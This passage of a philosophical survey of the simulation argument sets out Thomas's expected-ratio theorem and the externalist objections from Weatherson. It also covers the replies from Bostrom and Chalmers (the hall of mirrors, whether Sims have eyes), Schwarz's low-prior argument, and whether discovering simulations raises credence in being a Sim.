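Carlsmith avoids Birch's objection by making no claim about computers. On his version, a person cannot give much credence to the combination "most people like me are Sims, and I am not one", whatever she thinks about technology. Suppose she is 20% confident that most people like her are Sims and almost certain that she is not. She could keep the 20% and raise her credence in SIM to about 20%, or she could stay confident that she is human and lower the 20% to almost nothing. Carlsmith does not know which is right, so his version leaves open how seriously to take SIM.

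### The expected ratio

Thomas sees the same difficulty in finding evidence for a high ratio. If we discovered that our world contained far more Sims than people outside simulations, this would show that Sims outnumber unsimulated humans only if we were at the ground level of reality. He therefore asks what ratio a person should expect, supposing that she is unsimulated. Her evidence about computers is then evidence about the ground level, and she can use it without the selective scepticism that Birch describes.

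Thomas's other main premise is a form of indifference. If a person knows only that she belongs to the comparison class and that it contains r Sims for every unsimulated person, her odds of being a Sim should be r to 1. From this he proves that, if she knows only that she belongs to the class, her odds of being a Sim are at least as high as the ratio of Sims to unsimulated people she expects, supposing she is unsimulated.

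Suppose that, if she is unsimulated, there is a 0.9 chance that there are no Sims and a 0.1 chance that there are 100 for every unsimulated person. The expected ratio is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.

Let u be her credence that she is unsimulated. Her credence that she is unsimulated and lives in a world with 100 Sims per unsimulated person is then 0.1u. In such a world she is 100 times as likely to be a Sim as to be unsimulated, so her credence that she lives in one as a Sim is 100 × 0.1u, or 10u. The odds that she is a Sim are therefore at least 10 to 1. They could be higher, because she might also be a Sim in a world where nobody in the comparison class is unsimulated. So she must have a credence of at least 10/11, or about 0.91, that she is a Sim, even though she would think Sims unlikely to exist if she were unsimulated.

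Carlsmith does not think we have to accept this. He warns against assuming that our ordinary credences stay the same on the supposition that we are unsimulated. Suppose the person treats 0.9 and 0.1 as her overall credences in the two kinds of world. Dividing the 0.1 in the ratio 100 to 1 gives her a credence of about 0.099 in SIM and 0.001 in being unsimulated in a world full of Sims. On the supposition that she is unsimulated, the chance of a world with Sims is then about 0.0011, so the expected ratio is 0.11 and her odds of being a Sim are about 1 to 9. This is consistent with Thomas's theorem. The two calculations differ only in whether the forecast of 0.1 is a credence on the supposition that she is unsimulated or an overall credence. Thomas has a case for the first reading, since evidence about our descendants' plans is evidence about the ground level only if we live there. But most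 people who make such forecasts have never considered that they might be Sims, and it is unclear which credence they have in mind.

Thomas must also choose a comparison class. He provisionally counts people who live on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth, and treats this choice as a stipulation. Any class will do if the expected ratio within it is high and the rest of a person's evidence is nearly irrelevant to whether she is a Sim. He admits a trade-off between these conditions. If some fact about her seems relevant, he can add it to the definition of the class, but this may lower the expected ratio. At the extreme, the class contains only people with exactly her experiences. If she is unsimulated, she is certain to be in it, whereas a Sim would be in it only if its experiences matched hers in every detail. The expected ratio is then close to 0, and the theorem implies only that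 her odds of being a Sim are at least that ratio. This gives her no reason to think that she is a Sim, though it does not show that she is human.

Counting a broader class of people can give a higher expected ratio of Sims to unsimulated humans, but it ignores evidence that may matter. Suppose that, among everyone with human-type experiences, there are 100 Sims for every unsimulated human. Suppose also that one unsimulated human in ten lives in a world like ours, but only one Sim in a thousand does, because simulators prefer other settings. Someone who sees a twenty-first-century world like ours should then lower her odds of being a Sim from 100:1 to 1:1.

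## Whether you can see that you are not simulated

Comparison classes usually group people by their experiences. That would be enough if people with the same experiences always had the same evidence, but in *Are You a Sim?* Weatherson questions whether they do. If unsimulated humans have evidence that Sims lack, the independence premise is false.

### Daggers and eyes

Weatherson's first version of this objection uses externalism about evidence, the view that evidence can include facts about a person's surroundings. Suppose one person sees a dagger while another hallucinates one, and things seem the same to both. An externalist can say that their evidence differs, because only the first has a dagger in front of her. Likewise, an unsimulated human who sees a dagger has different evidence from a Sim who has the same experience of a simulated dagger.

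The Sim may be unable to tell that her evidence is different. Weatherson, following the philosopher Timothy Williamson, replies that this is a problem only if people always know exactly what their evidence is, and he finds that implausible.

His other version comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who took our evidence to be the stimulation of our sense organs. If Rat's evidence includes the fact that something is irritating her eyes in a certain way, then she has eyes. A Sim has at most simulated eyes, which Weatherson says are not eyes, so Rat's credence that she is human should be 1. He calls this version internalist because the stimulation happens inside her body. But this report uses "internalism about evidence" for the view that only how things seem to someone counts as evidence, which this version denies.

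Weatherson does not try to prove either version. He argues that Bostrom needs a reason to think people with the same conscious experiences have the same evidence, and that Bostrom has not clearly given one.

### Martinis

In his 2004 blog post, Brian Weatherson argues that an unsimulated human may be able to tell that she is not a Sim, even though a Sim cannot tell that she is not an unsimulated human. For example, he can safely walk down steep steps after two martinis but not after four. After four, he can't tell that his abilities are any worse than they were after two. It does not follow that after two he can't tell that the steps are safe for him. In a more extreme case, a person can easily tell that she is not a rock, even though a rock cannot tell that it is not a person. Weatherson thinks that unsimulated humans likewise have an ability that Sims lack, which is to form reliable beliefs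 about material things by looking at them.

Daniel Elstein, a commenter on the post, replied that someone who can't tell when he is drunk can't tell when he is sober either. This seems too strong, since alcohol impairs the judgement that a sober person uses to tell that he is sober. But a Sim may reason as well as we do, from experiences that seem just like ours. The martini example removes one argument against Weatherson, but only externalism gives unsimulated humans the extra ability he attributes to them.

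Another commenter, Monica, found it odd to assume that you are material in order to show that you are. Weatherson agrees that this would beg the question against a sceptic, who accepts none of our beliefs about the world. But Bostrom's argument is supposed to start from our ordinary beliefs, so Weatherson thinks he may use the belief that he is material until Bostrom shows that it is false.

This fairly describes where the argument may start, but a person can start with an ordinary belief and then learn something that should make her give it up.

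### The hall of mirrors

In his 2005 reply, *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom argues that even if seeing an object normally gives us better evidence than hallucinating one, it may not when we know that illusions are common. Someone who knows she is in a hall of mirrors can't simply trust what she sees, even if she happens to be looking at a real object. Bostrom thinks we would be in a similar position if we knew that almost everyone with experiences like ours was a Sim.

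David Chalmers develops this reply with a series of cases in *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024). He first supposes that a reliable authority tells you that half the people in the world, selected at random, have just received a drug that makes them hallucinate normal-looking surroundings. You seem to see a cat, and you are in fact seeing normally. Chalmers thinks you should still be only 50% confident that you are seeing a cat. Next he supposes that in nine out of ten countries, all the apparent zebras in zoos are holograms. He thinks a visitor who sees a real zebra, but has no reason to think her country is special, should be 90% confident that it is a hologram. Likewise, if all the apparent tables in nine out of ten worlds are simulations, she should be 90% confident that she is a Sim.

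An externalist might say that the drug case depends on random selection, since everyone had a 50% chance of getting the drug, whereas nobody picks people at random to be Sims. The zebra case answers this objection, because 90% still seems right there even though nobody picked the visitor's country at random and she may have lived there all her life.

The statistic about tables can lower Rat's confidence that she is not a Sim only by removing from her evidence the fact that she sees an unsimulated table, leaving the fact that she seems to see a table. If her evidence still includes seeing an unsimulated table, it entails that she is not a Sim, and ordinary updating on information about other people cannot make that less than certain. Chalmers says that most externalists allow other information to defeat perceptual evidence in some way like this. He names Maria Lasonen-Aarnio as an exception.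 On her view, the visitor might still know that she is seeing a zebra, although it would be unreasonable for her to believe it. Her view does not help Weatherson much, because he wants to show that Rat can be confident that she is human without being irrational.

Weatherson might ask how Rat could know that most people are Sims. The zoo visitor can learn about holograms without relying on the zebra in front of her, but Rat's evidence about computers comes from a world that may itself be simulated, which is why Birch distrusts it. Still, Weatherson allows that Rat knows a high fraction of people are Sims, and as long as Weatherson allows this, the hall of mirrors is a strong objection.

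### Whether Sims have eyes

Bostrom also replies that a Sim need not be badly deceived. She may be right that she has eyes and that there is a table in her room, and her only mistake may be not realising that a computer is producing them.

Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, likewise argues that most of our beliefs would be true in a perfect simulation, partly because of what our words mean. He thinks photons are whatever plays the role that physics gives to photons. If digital processes play that role in our world, then photons are digital processes, and they are real. Thomas explains that, on the same view, "eyeballs" refers to whatever visual apparatus people in the speaker's world have. So a Sim who says she has eyeballs is right, and having eyeballs is no evidence about whether one is a Sim.

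If Chalmers is right, Weatherson's argument from Quine fails, but Chalmers's account of meaning is controversial. The philosopher Terry Horgan, to whom Chalmers replies, thinks our experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties and that nothing in a simulation has them. Schwarz is not convinced by Chalmers either, though he isn't sure Chalmers is wrong.

Bostrom can give both replies, even though one treats Sims as victims of illusion and the other treats them as mostly right, because the replies cover different cases. If simulated tables are real tables, then Sims and unsimulated humans both see tables, and seeing one favours neither hypothesis. If simulated tables are not real, then most people who seem to see tables are under an illusion, and anyone who knows this is in the same position as someone in the hall of mirrors.

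### From 99% to 100%

Bostrom restated another argument for his principle in emails to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2011), who published them on his blog. He argued that if everyone with our observations were a Sim, we could deduce that we were Sims, so as the simulated fraction approaches 100%, our credence in SIM should gradually approach 1. Schwitzgebel objected that as long as one person is unsimulated, her grounds for thinking she is unsimulated may differ from those of all the Sims. If 10,000 deluded people have believed that they were Napoleon, the real Napoleon should not reduce his credence that he is Napoleon to 1 in 10,000.

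Bostrom asked whether the alternative to the indifference principle was a credence of 1 in SIM if everyone is a Sim and 0 if even one person like him is not. An externalist whose evidence rules out SIM can avoid that jump. Her evidence rules out a simulated fraction of 100%, because she is one of the people counted. Her credence in SIM is 0 conditional on any lower fraction her evidence allows. Conditional on 100%, it is undefined, because the usual formula would divide by her credence in that fraction, which is 0.

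Even someone who accepts that credence should rise smoothly need not accept Bostrom's principle. Suppose that Rat's evidence does not rule out SIM but is a million times likelier for an unsimulated human than for a Sim. Her credence then changes as follows:

| Simulated fraction | Odds of SIM before her evidence | Odds of SIM after it | Credence in SIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | about 1 to 10,000 | about 0.0001 |
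| 0.999999 | about a million to 1 | about 1 to 1 | about 0.5 |
| 0.999999999 | about a billion to 1 | about 1,000 to 1 | about 0.999 |

Her credence rises smoothly towards 1, but it is still tiny when the simulated fraction is 99%. The argument therefore does not show what her credence should be at 99%.

Bostrom added a betting case in which someone moves in and out of a simulation on alternate days without noticing. Every morning she pays $90 for a ticket that pays $100 if she is not simulated that day, so she gains $10 on one day and loses $90 on the next. Jeremy, a commenter on Schwitzgebel's post, gave an externalist reply to such bets, that the real Napoleon should bet that he is Napoleon and people who falsely believe they are Napoleon should not. But the woman cannot follow such advice, because on simulated days she would also think that she was unsimulated. Schwitzgebel pointed out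 that a rational person can lose money simply because she knows less than her betting partner. In this case, though, the ticket seller makes money without knowing which day is which.

An externalist should concede this case, since the woman knows that what she sees is illusory every other day. But her bets are foolish because of that knowledge, as in the hall of mirrors, and the argument from rising fractions adds nothing.

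### A vast and mostly lifeless universe

Thomas thinks the simulation argument has harder cases than eyes and tables. We ordinarily take ourselves to know that the universe is more than 10 billion years old and that vast parts of it were lifeless for billions of years. Simulators could save effort by simulating only a small inhabited region and making the rest appear to exist. Chalmers's account of "eyeballs" does not help, because a Sim could have real eyes and still be wrong about distant galaxies.

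This creates a dilemma for Thomas's own argument, which relies on the ratio of Sims to unsimulated people that a person should expect if she is unsimulated. If his comparison class includes only people whose universe really is vast and mostly lifeless, it may contain few Sims, in which case the expected ratio will be low. If he drops this condition, a person who knows that her universe is like this has further evidence that she is unsimulated.

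He suggests three ways out, without committing himself to any of them:

- **Internalism about evidence.** A person's evidence may include only that the universe appears vast and mostly lifeless. Thomas can then define the comparison class by this appearance, which most Sims may share. But he would rather keep externalism, and he notes that it is not always clear which propositions internalists count as evidence.
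- **Externalism without the knowledge.** A person's evidence may be what she knows, but she may not be able to know that her universe is mostly lifeless. Bostrom could say that illusions are common because most people are Sims, but Thomas's argument does not assume that they are. He argues instead that the appearances alone strongly support SIM. If the expected ratio is 10, for example, they make the odds of SIM at least 10 to 1. If no simulated universe is vast and mostly lifeless, the probability that hers is can be no more than 1/11. Thomas thinks this could prevent her from knowing that it is, but he admits that he has no compelling argument for this.
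- **A partial retreat.** If she is in fact unsimulated, she may know that her universe is mostly lifeless, and her evidence may support being unsimulated. But because the appearances point the other way, it may still be reasonable for her to have credences that don't match her evidence, or to give up the belief about the universe.

The last option would be a considerable concession for Thomas. He set out to show that our evidence supports SIM, but he would be accepting that an unsimulated person's evidence may support the opposite.

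### A low prior credence in SIM

In his 2026 post, Schwarz argues that simulation scenarios deserve negligible credence even before we consider our evidence, because they are sceptical scenarios. His argument therefore doesn't rely on any special evidence from perception. He compares simulation scenarios with worlds that match everything we have observed but turn into plum jam tomorrow, and with a scenario in which he seems to be typing in a café but is really Napoleon on a battlefield. All of these fit his evidence, but he thinks it would be irrational to take them seriously.

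Weatherson considers Chalmers's objection that a Sim's ordinary beliefs may be true. He replies that even then, SIM posits an unobserved layer of reality, and we should not add layers without need. He also admits that he is begging the question against anyone who thinks we are in a simulation, but he does not think he has to argue with sceptics on their own terms.

Schwarz's appeal to simplicity is not a direct reply to Bostrom's principle. If most people are Sims, the extra layer of reality exists whether or not Rat is simulated, so simplicity gives her no reason to think that she isn't. Schwarz therefore needs his other reason, that rationality forbids taking seriously the idea that one's experiences are deceptive. Chalmers disagrees with him on this point.

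Schwarz's second premise is that his rich and coherent experiences are somewhat more likely outside simulations, because most programs that could generate a simulation scenario would produce more fragmented and chaotic experiences. He answers the objection that simulators would want coherent experiences by saying that we have no prior reason to think so, or even to think that anyone is running the computers. This argument may lower the prior probability of SIM, but Bostrom's fraction counts only people with human-type experiences, so a program that produces chaotic experiences adds nobody to the count.

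Schwarz also argues that the simulation argument undermines itself. He compares it with an argument about Boltzmann brains, brains that form by chance from randomly moving matter. Suppose physics implies that most beings with our experiences are Boltzmann brains. If we conclude that we are Boltzmann brains too, we lose our reason to trust the physics, which also gave us reason to think we live on a planet. Schwarz would keep the physics and reject indifference about who one is, and he recommends the same response to the simulation argument.

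*The Simulation Argument FAQ*, on Bostrom's website, answers this worry with the reply that Birch rejected: either we are in a simulation, or we can take our evidence about computers at face value. It adds that if we are in one, we at least know that the underlying reality permits simulations. Chalmers says that Sims, unlike Boltzmann brains, can generally trust their reasoning and most of their beliefs. Schwarz concedes that if Chalmers is right, the argument may not undermine itself as long as it uses only claims about what exists in our world. He would still reject indifference, because a Sim's methods would lead her to conclude wrongly that some things do not exist, such as further layers of reality.

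### Discovering simulations

According to Thomas, someone who found a secret laboratory running quadrillions of simulated worlds would not have to become more confident that she is a Sim. The main reason, which he credits to Peter Lewis (2013) in *The Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument*, is that most simulated worlds may run no simulations of their own, so finding some in one's own world can be evidence that it is not simulated. By contrast, Greene holds in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that if we believe our civilisation will one day run many simulations of its ancestry, we should believe that we are probably in one now.

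In an example from Thomas, people at the ground level run 100 simulated worlds, people in each of these run 100 more, and the process stops there. Of the 10,100 simulated worlds, 10,000, or about 99%, contain no simulations. Suppose that every world has the same population and that Rat knows about this arrangement but not which world she is in. By Bostrom's principle, her odds of being a Sim are 10,100 to 1. If she then finds simulations running in her own world, it must be either the ground level or one of the first 100 simulated worlds. Her odds fall to 100 to 1, so she should still think she is a Sim. If no simulated world contained simulations, the same discovery would prove that she was unsimulated.

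Suppose instead that she had divided her credence equally between this arrangement and a world with no simulations. Her credence in SIM would start at about 0.5, and the discovery would raise it to 100/101, or about 0.99, by ruling out the world without simulations. Greene's claim is therefore plausible for someone who doubted that such simulations existed, but the same discovery can lower the credence of someone who already expected them.

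Thomas also points out that a visitor to the laboratory sees computers, not the people inside them, so she may learn only that her world appears to contain simulations. That would strongly support SIM only if such appearances were much more likely for Sims than for unsimulated people, and he sees no reason to think they are.

Finding simulations also doesn't make it likely that you are in one of the ones you found. Chalmers discusses a related case in his *Online Appendices for Reality+*, in which a woman presses a red button and creates a trillion Sims, each of whom has the experience of pressing a green button. She knows she is not one of them, because her button is red, but she might be one of a trillion red-button Sims created by someone who pressed a green button. Chalmers thinks she could reasonably become confident that she is a Sim, by much the same reasoning as in Carlsmith's bookshelf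 story.
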